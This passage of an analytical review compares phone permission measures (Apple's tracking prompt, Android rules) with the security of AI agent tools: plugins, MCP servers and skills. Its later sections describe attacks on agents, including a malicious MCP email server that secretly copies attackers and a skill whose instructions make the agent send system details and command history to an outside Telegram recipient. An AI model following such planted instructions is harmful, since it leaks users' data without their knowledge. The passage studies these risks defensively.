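France objected to the prompt's unequal design, and Italy objected that developers had to ask users twice, once for Apple and once under data protection law. The Polish authority found that other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple's own advertisements avoided, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). None of these decisions abolished the prompt.

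The German case is the most detailed. ZAW's *Anticompetitive Effects of Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework* (2026) recounts that eight media and advertising associations filed the complaint that started it in April 2021, the month the prompt appeared. ZAW represents the German advertising industry, so its paper is the complainants' account. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has extended powers over Apple because it ruled in 2023 that the company was of "paramount significance" for competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed the ruling in March 2025 (Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Apple*). MacTech's *Apple and Germany reach an agreement about App Tracking Transparency* (2026) reports that Apple still considers its rules lawful but offered changes to end the case.

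Under those commitments, Apple must remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt that other companies' apps show. PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that developers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their app, and three ways to avoid asking the same person for consent twice. The commitments apply only in Germany, but iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026) notes that they could influence other EU countries.

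Users may not find the new prompts clearer. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated consent requests. It is also hard to predict how many more people will agree to tracking. DeGiulio and colleagues found that wording had little effect, but they changed only the developer's line, not Apple's own text, which Germany has ordered Apple to rewrite. Apple has four months from formal delivery of the decision, dated 13 August, so its deadline is no earlier than 13 December 2026.

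## Which measures reduced harm on phones

Apple's tracking prompt reduced the flow of advertising identifiers, and Google's ban reduced the number of apps that could read text messages. Few researchers have studied whether fewer people then lost money or ended up with an infected phone. Fraud is much harder to observe than an app's permission requests, which are in a public file.

### From request to harm

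Excessive access usually causes harm in four steps: an app requests access, the user grants it, data flows, and someone suffers harm. Suppose a weather app requests contacts, the user taps "Allow", the app's advertising library uploads the address book, and a fraudster who buys the data poses as one of the user's friends. Harm here means a loss that a victim could report, such as stolen money. The upload is already a loss of privacy, but it counts here as a data flow.

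A measure can reduce unneeded permission requests without reducing the flow of user data. In an invented example, 1,000 apps each have one unneeded permission. In 600 of them it is a leftover that no code uses, and in the other 400 it feeds advertising. A warning that persuades 500 developers to delete leftovers halves the unneeded requests but leaves the data flow unchanged. Google's warning to developers may have had partly this effect, because it did not flag any permission that many similar apps requested for advertising.

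Harm can also happen when no permission has been granted. Some apps took data they had no permission to access, and a fraudster who talks someone into making a bank transfer needs no app permission.

For most measures, the evidence covers only permission requests or grants. To measure data flows, researchers have to inspect apps and capture their traffic, and Kollnig and colleagues complain that Apple's default encryption of free apps pushes independent researchers into legal grey areas. Evidence on harm comes mainly from fraud complaints and malware records.

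### Fraud complaints after Apple's tracking limit

Bian and colleagues tested whether Apple's tracking limit reduced financial fraud. The limit applied only to iPhones, so areas with many iPhones should have benefited more than areas with many Android phones. They could not see which phone a fraud victim owned, so they estimated the iPhone share in each US zip code using phone location data from the company SafeGraph on devices that visited shops and banks. The average share was 46%, and half of all zip codes were between 39% and 52%.

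They measured fraud by complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that handles complaints about financial companies, from January 2019 to June 2022. In simplified form, their model is

complaints per 1,000 residents = exp(zip code effect + county-and-month effect + β × iPhone share × after)

where "after" is 1 from May 2021 and 0 before. The zip code effect accounts for anything constant about a place, such as how readily its residents complain. The county-and-month effect accounts for anything that affects a whole county at once, such as news of a local fraud. β then shows whether complaints changed differently in zip codes with more iPhones than in others in the same county. The estimate was −0.621. An extra ten percentage points of iPhone share therefore went with about 6% fewer complaints after the change, since exp(−0.0621) is 0.94.

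Several checks support a link between the fall in complaints and personal data. Before April 2021, complaints followed similar trends in zip codes with many iPhones and in those with few. The fall was concentrated in complaints about credit reports (5.5%) and debt collection (5.7%), where criminals can use stolen identities, while complaints about student loans and mortgages did not change significantly. Companies with an iPhone app also had fewer cyber incidents afterwards, relative to companies without one. On dark web forums, where criminals trade data, posts about Apple devices fell by more than 30% relative to posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. The researchers call the dark web evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

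They also studied a change in the opposite direction, the US Congress's 2017 repeal of privacy rules for internet providers. Complaints then rose by about 4% to 6% more in areas whose providers collected more data. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the rules had never taken effect. One of the two measures of data collection also came from Apple's privacy labels, which did not exist until more than three years after the repeal.

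The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

| Version of the estimate | Fall in complaints per ten extra points of iPhone share |
|---|---|
| CFPB complaints, main model | 6.1% |
| CFPB complaints, by county instead of zip code | 3.7% |
| CFPB complaints, allowing for age, education, income and unemployment | Smaller, by up to half |
| Identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 2.5% |
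| All consumer complaints in the FTC's database | 1.1% |

The June 2023 draft by Bian and colleagues estimated that complaints fell about 3% for every 10% more people who refused tracking. The August 2025 revision estimates up to 7.3%, so the result depends a good deal on the data and the model. At the average iPhone share, the main estimate implies that Apple's rule cut CFPB complaints by about a quarter (1 − exp(−0.621 × 0.46) = 0.25). That is a lot for a rule whose main technical effect was to withhold one advertising identifier. The same calculation for the FTC's full database gives 5%, which is easier to believe.

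People with iPhones tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic affected rich and poor areas differently. Bian and colleagues tested for this confound by moving the start date to each of the first two rounds of stimulus payments, and found no effect at either date. But the estimate grew when they extended the data to 2024. Developers were replacing the advertising identifier with email addresses in those years, so one might have expected the effect to shrink. The growth could mean that the benefit built up over time, or that something else set areas with more iPhones apart from the rest.

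Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fraud, since some concern honest mistakes on a credit report and many victims never complain. Criminals may also have switched to Android users, which would make the iPhone areas look better without reducing fraud overall. Bian and colleagues argue against this, noting that the effect was largest where most people had iPhones, but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule it out.

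They estimate that consumers save roughly $274 million a year, based on the $6 billion in fraud losses in the FTC's database for 2021. They multiply by the 83% of iPhone users who refused tracking, although the 1.1% estimate should already reflect those refusals. Without that step, the saving would be $330 million. Both figures depend on an estimated fall in fraud that caused losses, and that fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

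### Malware by source of installation

Studies of phone malware usually compare apps from Google Play with apps from elsewhere. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The researchers counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus engines flagged it, which included malware and lesser nuisances such as apps that bombard users with ads. Between 10% and 24% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how many engines had to agree.

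Of the apps people installed through Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from the web. Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google Play, but some others were up to 19 times as risky. Because of its size, Google Play was still the source of 67% of all unwanted installs. Web downloads made up less than 0.1% of installs.

Google Play supplied 87% of installs and 67% of unwanted installs, while other stores supplied 5.7% and 10.4%. An install from another store was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play ((10.4 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67 ÷ 87)). This is about half the ratio of 3.2% to 0.6%, apparently because those percentages count apps rather than installs.

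In its security report for 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. In August 2025 Google reported over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet than on Google Play, and by 2026 the figure was 90 times. Google didn't explain in its announcements whether the ratio counts apps, installs or devices. The rise from 50 to 90 could reflect more malware outside the store, less inside it or a different counting method.

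None of these ratios measures the effect of store review, because people who install apps from websites may take more risks in general, and many live in countries where Google Play is restricted. The low rates in some rival stores suggest that screening can work without Google. Android Authority (2026) argues that Google's new rules for sideloading address the wrong problem because millions of people meet malware in Google Play itself. The 67% share supports part of that argument, although a single install from Google Play is much less risky than one from the web.

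Newer versions of Android also have lower infection rates. The technology site Gadget Hacks, using Google's data, gives a rate of 0.66% for Android 5, which had install-time permissions, and 0.06% for Android 9, which had runtime prompts. But Android 9 also had years of other security improvements, and its users had newer phones, so the prompts may account for some or none of the difference.

### Blocked installs in Singapore

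Singapore provides the best evidence on blocking risky apps, because its police count malware scams separately. In these scams, a criminal persuades someone to install an app that can, for example, read text messages from the victim's bank. Victims reported 1,899 cases in 2023 and lost more than S$34.1 million, according to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing* (2024).

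In February 2024 Google chose Singapore for the first trial of its block on sideloaded apps that request sensitive permissions. Singapore had 95 malware scam cases in the first half of 2024, about 90% below the 2023 rate.

We can't attribute all of that fall to Google's block. Banks and the authorities introduced their own protections over the same period. A single total for 2023 does not show whether cases were already dropping before February, and there was no comparison country. Still, the block stops the kind of app these scams depend on, and the timing is consistent with it having helped.

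Some scams continued. From February 2025 the police recorded another 128 cases with losses of at least S$2.4 million, according to scam.sg's *Police Advisory on Malware Scams affecting Android users*. The average loss per case was similar, at about S$18,000 in 2023 and S$19,000 in this later group. In June 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on malware enabled scams on android devices targeting senior citizens* warned of cases that used advertisements on TikTok.

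Total scam losses in Singapore rose from S$651.8 million in 2023 to S$1,112.4 million in 2024, even though the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) reported a notable drop in malware cases. Some criminals may have switched from malware to other methods, but this can explain only a small part of the S$460 million increase, which was more than 13 times the amount lost to malware scams in 2023.

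Most scams never depended on permissions. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that victims transferred the money themselves in 81.8% of cases. The share was 80.8% in the first half of 2026, according to the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Some criminals had victims go to official stores and download investment apps that displayed invented profits. Such an app needs little more than internet access, so a permission rule would not stop it.

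Singapore's police figures could also provide an early test of Google's identity checks for developers, but malware cases were already so few that the figures might not visibly change even if the checks work.

### The measures side by side

The table lists the measures that Google and Apple applied to ordinary permissions. It also includes two others, because those two are the ones with evidence on harm. "Academic" means that university researchers led the main studies.

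| Measure | Link tested | Size of effect | Quality of design | Source's interest | Known displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time list | Requests | 17% of users looked; popular apps kept adding permissions | Weak, no comparison group | Academic | Not measured |
| Privacy labels | Data flows | No reduction measured; 11% to 29% of popular apps had a false label | Tests accuracy, not effect | Academic | Not measured |
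| Runtime prompts | Requests and grants | 2% to 6% fewer non-essential requests; about 1 in 6 decisions refused access | Fair for requests, weaker for grants (paid volunteers) | Academic | Old target versions; silent grants within a group |
| Version deadlines | Requests | 150,000 apps adopted prompts in 2018 | Weak, no comparison group | Google's own figure | Apps that stop updating |
| Developer warnings | Requests | 59% of warned apps removed a permission, against 45% of similar apps | Fair, but not random | Google's own researchers | Not measured |
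| Ban on reading texts and call logs | Requests | 98% fewer apps with access | Weak, a bare percentage | Google's own figure | Not measured |
| Pickers | None | No count published | None | Google sets the rule | Old target versions |
| Store review | Requests | 255,000 apps stopped in 2025 | Weak, undefined total | Google's own figure | Sideloading |
| Developer identity checks | None | Too early | None | Google's own malware ratio | Slower route for unregistered apps |
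| Blocking risky installs | Harm | Malware scams in Singapore down about 90% | Weak, other measures at the same time | Police figures | Possibly other scams |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Data flows and harm | No identifier after refusal; 1% to 6% fewer complaints per ten points of iPhone share | Best available for harm | Academics and an FTC economist | Fingerprinting, email addresses |

The labels have been more useful to researchers than to users. Knowledge at Wharton's *How data privacy concerns impact firm performance* describes a study of Apple's labels up to August 2021, in which about 60% of apps declared sharing customer data with third parties. Such figures come from developers' own declarations and aren't evidence that the labels reduced sharing.

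### What happens to 1,000 unneeded requests

The rates in the table count different things, so they are a weak basis for ranking the measures. Applied to 1,000 unneeded requests, the 15.4% refusal rate for requests without an explanation would leave 846, the 59% removal rate for warned apps would leave 410, and the 98% fall Google reported for texts and call logs would leave 20. That calculation would put bans first, developer warnings second and prompts a distant third.

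The middle figure is wrong for this purpose because 59% is the share of apps that removed any permission. Developers removed only 20% of the permissions that the warnings named, which leaves about 800 of the 1,000. The rate for prompts also needs adjusting because it covers every unexplained request, including ones the user needed. Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, which are closer to unneeded requests, and that leaves 731.

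| Measure | Left at the published rate | Left at the closer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime prompt | 846 | 731 |
| Developer warning | 410 | about 800 |
| Ban on texts and call logs | 20 | No closer rate published |

Prompts now do better than warnings. Some developers would have removed the permission even without a warning. If the comparison between warned and unwarned apps holds for single permissions, the warnings caused only about a quarter of the 200 removals, or 50 in every 1,000.

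Even the adjusted rates describe different populations. The prompt figures count decisions by volunteers on their own phones, where each refusal protects one person in one app. The warning figures count requests that almost no similar app made, which are probably the easiest for developers to give up, and each removal protects everyone who installs the update. The ban covered two kinds of data, and many affected apps had a narrower substitute available.

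The sources differ too. The 59% and the 98% are Google's own figures, and Google had a reason to present its policies as successful.

The starting assumption that all 1,000 requests are unneeded is also wrong for the ban, which removed some useful access. For example, owners of lost phones could no longer control them by text message. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests served features that users wanted. A ban that removed 98% of each kind would remove 98 of those requests along with 882 unneeded ones. A prompt at least lets people who want a feature keep it.

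### The ordering that remains

The ban reduced access more than prompts and warnings did, even if Google's figure is badly inflated. If two thirds of the apps that lost access would have dropped it anyway or left the store, the ban would have caused 327 removals per 1,000, still more than the 269 refusals in the best case for prompts. A ban that a store enforces very probably reduces access to the data it covers more than a prompt or a warning does, and around 90% confidence in that seems reasonable. This doesn't settle whether the reduction was worth the lost features.

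Prompts and warnings are too close to rank against each other. Both probably reduced harm more than the install-time permission list did, but the evidence against the list has no comparison group. Labels, pickers and identity checks can't be ranked, because nobody has published a measurement of how much access or data they removed.

Only Apple's tracking limit and Google's install block have any evidence of reducing harm. The operating system enforced both, and developers could not switch them off. This fits the view that technical limits reduce harm more than advice does, but two cases are too few to establish it, and Apple's limit also depended on users refusing to be tracked. Confidence that technical limits reduce harm more than prompts and warnings do should be about 65%. There is not enough data to rank the other measures by how much they reduced harm.

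## Plugins and MCP servers, 2023–2025

Google and Apple could put technical limits on apps because they control the operating systems that apps run on. OpenAI had much less control when it opened the first widely used store of agent tools in 2023. It could choose which tools to list, but each tool ran on its developer's own servers.

### Who checked the tools

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A plugin was a web service with two files, a manifest describing the plugin and a specification of the requests the service accepted. Users picked plugins from a store, turned them on, and signed in if the service needed an account. The model then decided when to call a plugin and what to send it. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. It retired plugins in April 2024.

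Custom GPTs replaced plugins. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT with custom instructions, and it can include actions, which call outside services much as plugins did. OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, with automated and human review. ChatGPT asks users before it connects to an outside service, but if the developer has labeled a request as not "consequential", users can choose to always allow it and stop seeing the prompt.

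MCP has no single store. Anyone can publish a server, and several companies run directories. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, PulseMCP, listed more than 6,000 servers. The protocol also has an official registry, which admits any server whose publisher can prove ownership of a GitHub repository or web domain. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that the registry requires no code review, security audit or malware scan, and that users may wrongly assume a listed server has passed one. Anthropic's directory for its Claude models is much smaller, with over 950 servers by July 2026.

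| Store | Who reviewed tools | What the user approved | What limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | OpenAI | Turning on the plugin, and any sign-in | What the model sent, and the scopes of any connected account |
| GPTs with actions, 2024 | OpenAI | Each connection, or all later ones at once | The same |
| Official MCP registry, 2025 | Nobody reviewed the code | Depends on the host | Token scopes for a remote server; the user's own rights for an unsandboxed local one |

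Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products, also describe an attack through an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service. The server blind-copied attackers on every email it sent. It needed access to outgoing mail to work, so a check for unused permissions would have found nothing.

### What plugins and GPT actions asked for

A plugin or action could get personal data without any permission. Its developer listed the fields each request should contain, such as a city or an email address, and the model filled them in from the conversation.

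*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined plugins in OpenAI's store, which then held a few hundred. Some plugins asked users for the login details to the users' own servers. The researchers were collecting examples of possible attacks, so the study does not estimate how common such requests were across the store.

Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied actions on a larger scale in *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*. They collected 119,543 GPTs and the 2,596 different actions in them, and used a language model to sort the fields in each action's specification by type of data. Some actions asked for passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. Only 5.8% of actions had privacy policies that clearly disclosed the data they collected.

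The same advertising and analytics actions also appeared in many GPTs, which would let their operators follow a user from one GPT to another. Actions inside one GPT share a conversation, so one action can be exposed to data the user gave for another. Jaff and colleagues estimated that this exposed an action to as much as 9.5 times more data than it collected itself. Advertising libraries on Android could similarly use any permission their host app held.

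These figures describe requests, much like counts of permissions in Android manifests. The researchers did not record users' conversations, so they could not tell how much personal data the model actually sent.

### What the code of 2,562 servers can do

Researchers could often read the source code of MCP servers. Li and colleagues collected 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market and searched their code for calls to sensitive functions.

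| Type of call | Example | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Connecting to a web address | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| File | Reading or writing a document | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Loading a library directly into memory | 25 | 1% |

A server can appear in more than one row. The scanner skipped code in third-party libraries, so it missed whatever those libraries do on their own. It may also have counted code that never runs.

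Li and colleagues conclude that MCP applications frequently operate with excessive privileges, and Bühler and colleagues cite them as reporting widespread over-privilege. Neither claim follows from the scan, because it shows what the code can do, and Li and colleagues did not test what each server's task needs.

One of their case studies has the same problem. They assign a "misinformation risk" to a server that posts to the social network X, because its operator could alter a user's posts before publishing them. The operator of almost any tool that posts on someone's behalf could do this, and the study describes no case of it happening.

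Li and colleagues also report that less popular servers make more dangerous calls. They cite 1,837 calls from projects with at most 10 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. But 1,837 is the number of servers in that group, since the group totals add up to 2,562, the number of servers studied. Dividing each group's count of dangerous calls by its number of servers largely reverses the finding.

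| GitHub stars | Servers | With network calls | With system calls | With file calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular projects probably have more code and more features, which would explain much of this. On phones, too, the most popular apps added the most permissions.

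### How broad access arises

A local server without a sandbox inherits the user's rights, so it gets broad access by default. Because it doesn't have to request that access, neither the user nor a store has a request to refuse.

A remote server gets its access from a token, and the token's scopes may be much wider than the task requires. Many remote servers pass requests to another company's service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found this in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in detail. Such a server holds a second token for the other service, and that token's scopes determine what the server can do with the user's account there. On GitHub, for example, an older type of token has a scope called "repo" that allows reading and changing every private repository the user can reach. With this type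 of token, a user who wants a summary of the bug reports in one private project would have to grant access to all of those repositories. GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to selected repositories.

A server can also offer the agent every tool it has. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, has more than 90 tools. A user who wants an agent to read bug reports may also give it tools that change code or merge other people's work. The token still limits what those tools can do, so an agent with a read-only token can call a tool that edits files, but the call will fail. Limiting both the tool list and the token's permissions gives the user some protection if either one is too broad.

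Tool descriptions take up space in a model's prompt even when the tools go unused. The descriptions of GitHub's tools total more than 46,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads, not access tokens), or about 500 per tool. The host normally puts them into the prompt before the user has asked for anything, which leaves less room for the task. Users and host makers therefore have a reason to shorten a tool list, whereas a phone developer could leave an unneeded permission in a manifest for years without noticing.

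That pressure may not reduce access, though. GitHub lets users load only some groups of tools or run the server in read-only mode, and both limit what the agent can do. But a host can also shorten the prompt by loading each tool's description only when the model looks for it, and the agent can still reach every tool.

### One login for every caller

Android can identify which app is requesting the user's location, but an MCP server may not be able to identify its caller. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a server logs in to an account once and then acts for anyone who can reach it.

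Another example of the confused deputy is a server for the workplace chat service Slack. The server logs in with a powerful Slack token when it starts and reuses that login for every later request. Anyone who can send it requests can therefore read or post messages without a Slack password. Slack receives the same valid token each time, so it cannot tell who made the request.

Huang and colleagues built a tool that finds where a server's code starts handling each request. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as writing a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the tool sends a request and records whether it succeeds. They ran it on 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript and flagged 2,846 (46.4%).

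That figure covers more than reused logins. The researchers found 1,279 servers with tools that had no authorization check, 242 that checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 whose checks relied on remembered state or covered only some requests. Some servers had more than one fault. By subtraction, between 1,567 and 1,881 servers, or 26% to 31% of the sample, had at least one of the last two faults.

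Even the lower range probably overstates the danger. An attacker must reach the server to exploit a reused login, and many local servers accept requests only from the host that started them. Under MCP's rules, such servers should not use its authorization system. Huang and colleagues tested local and remote servers behind the same proxy, so a local server without an authorization check could count as insecure even if no outsider could reach it.

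They also looked more closely at 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight (9%) had authentication problems that could let attackers run commands on the server remotely. This figure is a better guide to serious risk, although it covers only one kind of attack and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. Popular servers were not safer in the main scan, which flagged 65% of those with more than 1,000 stars and 52% of those with 50 or fewer.

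Huang and colleagues blame the developers of these servers, not the protocol, because MCP allows servers to store a login but doesn't require them to share it between callers. But MCP also doesn't specify how to tie a stored login to one caller, and many developers evidently didn't work that out.

### Five versions of the authorization rules

MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version had no authorization requirements for remote servers. Its maintainers have since revised the rules four times.

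| Version | Main change to authorization | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | No standard way to log in to a remote server |
| June 2025 | Hosts must name the server each token is for | Malicious servers obtaining tokens meant for others |
| November 2025 | Hosts can ask for more scopes as they need them | Broad access granted at the first login |
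| July 2026 | Hosts must check which login service replied, if the reply names it, and keep each service's credentials separate | Attackers making a host confuse two login services |

The March 2025 rules also required a safeguard against stolen login codes. The host creates a one-time secret and sends only a scrambled version of it when the login begins. After the user logs in, the host receives a short-lived code, which it exchanges for a token. It must send the original secret along with the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't get a token.

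Those rules also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a host register itself with a login service automatically. The Model Context Protocol (2025) justified this by noting that a host cannot know every server in advance. The maintainers later came to prefer having a host identify itself with a web address that the host's maker controls. In July 2026 they deprecated dynamic registration, so it still works but new software should not adopt it.

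Most of these changes affect who can obtain or use a token. Only the November 2025 change affects how much access a token grants, and it works only if the server asks for narrow scopes. The July 2026 version also deprecated Roots, a feature that let a host tell a server which folders to work in. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, developers should instead pass folder names to individual tools or put them in the server's settings. Roots never prevented a local server without a sandbox from opening other folders.

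Authorization is still optional. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from March 2025, but every version since then has labeled authorization as a whole "OPTIONAL". Under the current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), following the standard is recommended but not required for remote servers with authorization. The strict requirements, such as naming the server that a token is for, apply only to developers who choose to follow it.

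Developers have a reason to leave out authorization. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in July that authorization takes up most of the time people spend on integration.

### How many servers require a login

Zhou and colleagues used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible remote MCP servers, then contacted each one and confirmed 7,973. Of these, 40.6% let anyone use their tools without logging in and 29.0% relied on a fixed token or key. Only 30.5% used OAuth, the system that MCP's authorization rules are built on.

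In a random sample of the servers without a login, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (92%) lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers protected by a fixed token or key, so it is comparable to Zhou and colleagues' figure of about 70%, not 41%. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in how the studies chose servers. The most serious finding in *Exposed by Design* is that a pool of 640 servers offered 687 tools for running system commands without a login.

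Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, most often in dynamic client registration (96.6%). The sample was not typical, because it included only servers that supported dynamic registration and left out 316 that the researchers could not reach because of strict company controls. Well-protected servers were therefore less likely to be tested.

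### Android-style manifests for MCP servers

The authorization rules don't limit a local server, so Bühler and colleagues borrowed a solution from Android. Their system, AgentBound, gives each server a manifest listing the files, network addresses and other resources it may use. The server runs inside an enforcement program that blocks everything else. Developers don't have to change their servers, and enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds in tests.

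The researchers describe a tampered Google Maps server whose code appears to contact Google but sends requests to a different address, which it assembles from character codes. A manifest that allows only Google's address would block these requests. Such a manifest is stricter than Android's internet permission, which lets an app contact any address. When the researchers ran several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the attacks.

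To show that manifests would be practical, the researchers generated them automatically from the code of the 296 most popular MCP servers they could collect, and sent 96 to the servers' developers for review. Of the manifests that developers responded to, 80.9% needed no correction. Developers who reply may care more about security than those who don't, but this accuracy is enough to save developers most of the work of writing a manifest.

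A manifest generated from a server's code lists the access that the code uses. This removes unused access, but not access that the code uses and the task doesn't need. If a weather server uploads the user's contacts, its generated manifest will allow it to read them unless someone reviews the list and objects.

Bühler and colleagues also acknowledge that access control cannot prevent a server from misusing access that its manifest allows. The Postmark server only had to add a recipient to emails it was supposed to send, so a correct manifest would probably not have stopped it.

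## Skill marketplaces, 2026

AgentBound can confine an MCP server because the server is a program, but a skill may contain only written instructions, which an agent follows with whatever access it already has. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard by December. Willison (2025) liked how short the standard was but called it "quite heavily under-specified". He thought it might join MCP at the foundation that had recently taken over that protocol.

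### What a skill contains

Every skill folder has a file called SKILL.md. It opens with a few labelled fields, called the frontmatter, that give the skill's name and describe when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference files.

An agent loads a skill in stages. It first sees only the name and description, then reads the instructions when a request seems to match, and runs a script if the instructions call for it. Anthropic points out that long reference material therefore takes up almost no context until the agent needs it. As a result, users have little reason to remove skills they no longer use, whereas unused MCP tools can crowd the model's prompt.

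A skill's instructions carry authority because the model acts on what it reads. Marking outside text as data makes prompt injection less likely, but doing this to a skill would defeat its purpose, since the user has chosen to have the agent follow it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this authority from privilege. Installing a skill adds no new access to the session, but it lets the skill's author direct how the agent uses the files, network connection and passwords it can already reach.

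A published skill called "deep-work" is described as a tool that keeps a local record of a user's focused work sessions and charts them. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, and to collect details of the computer, its network settings and its command history to send out. A user who asks for last week's chart would get it and probably not notice the other activity.

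### Pre-approved tools

Under the Agent Skills standard, a skill's frontmatter can include an experimental field called "allowed-tools", which lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". Support for the field may vary between agents. The standard's example pre-approves two command-line programs and reading files.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists the tools the agent can use without asking for confirmation. Despite its name, the field doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. For example, a weather skill that lists only a tool for fetching web pages can still instruct the agent to open the user's documents, though the agent may ask first.

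Anthropic's software kit for building agents has a similarly named list. According to Anthropic, the list controls whether a call is approved, not whether the tool is available. A developer who wants to limit which tools an agent can use can choose a mode that denies any call that earlier rules haven't decided.

This reverses the incentive that Android gave developers, because listing more tools in a skill reduces what users have to approve, while adding permissions to an Android manifest increased it. Leaving a tool off the list also only makes a skill less convenient, whereas an Android app breaks without a permission it needs.

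Pandey and colleagues could read the frontmatter of 6,061 skills, and only 770 (12.7%) pre-approved any tool. For those 770, they compared the pre-approved tools with what the skills' files could do.

| Comparison of the list with the skill's files | Skills | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Leaves out access only | 300 | 39% |
| Includes unneeded access only | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

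The 457 incomplete lists misinform a reviewer but leave the prompts in place. The 304 lists that include too much are riskier because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. These lists appear in 5% of skills with readable frontmatter.

Pandey and colleagues contrast this with phones, where developers mostly asked for too much. They attribute the difference to enforcement, since a phone app could not use access it had not requested, while a skill can. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords or to environment variables, the settings where many programs keep their keys. Four separate proposals to the standard's maintainers would add fields for declaring such access.

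### How many skills there are

Three counts often appear together as a growth curve, but each counts something different.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15,082 | Listings on one marketplace, skillsmp |
| January 2026 | 73,193 | Listings on skillsmp, from a later crawl |
| March 2026 | 238,180 | Unique skills on three distribution platforms and GitHub |

The first figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They also collected 27,365 listings from a second marketplace, skills.rest, so the 15,082 was about a third of their total of 42,447. They were left with 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages, and skills whose source had disappeared.

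The fivefold rise on skillsmp in a month may be due as much to the site's indexing as to authors writing more skills. The marketplace gathers skills from public repositories, so its total grows whenever it indexes more of GitHub, even if nobody writes a new one. The two crawls may also have covered different parts of the site.

The best available comparison is between the 31,132 distinct skills found in December and the 238,180 found in March, nearly eight times as many. Part of that increase comes from searching more places, including GitHub itself. The number of skills certainly grew fast, but these counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate or to tell how many skills people use.

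### SkillScope and the user's request

Wu and colleagues built SkillScope to find skills that do more than the user's request requires. This is the access in U but not in N, which Stowaway could not detect on phones. The program works in four steps:

1. It breaks the skill into single actions, such as reading a file or sending a report, drawn from both the instructions and the scripts. It links them in a graph that records which action leads to which.
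2. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones as candidates.
3. The program traces the paths through the graph that reach each candidate. A language model turns each path into a request that a user might make, with sample files if the task needs them.
4. The program runs the skill twice on each request in an isolated environment, once as published and once without the candidate action.

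For a request p, an action a is over-privileged if

(p does not authorise a) or (a is unnecessary for p)

An action is unnecessary if the second run still carries out the essential steps and achieves what the user asked. A language model judges both conditions. For example, a weather skill might always email its forecast to a colleague. The email is over-privileged if the user only asks whether it will rain, but not if the user asks to share the forecast.

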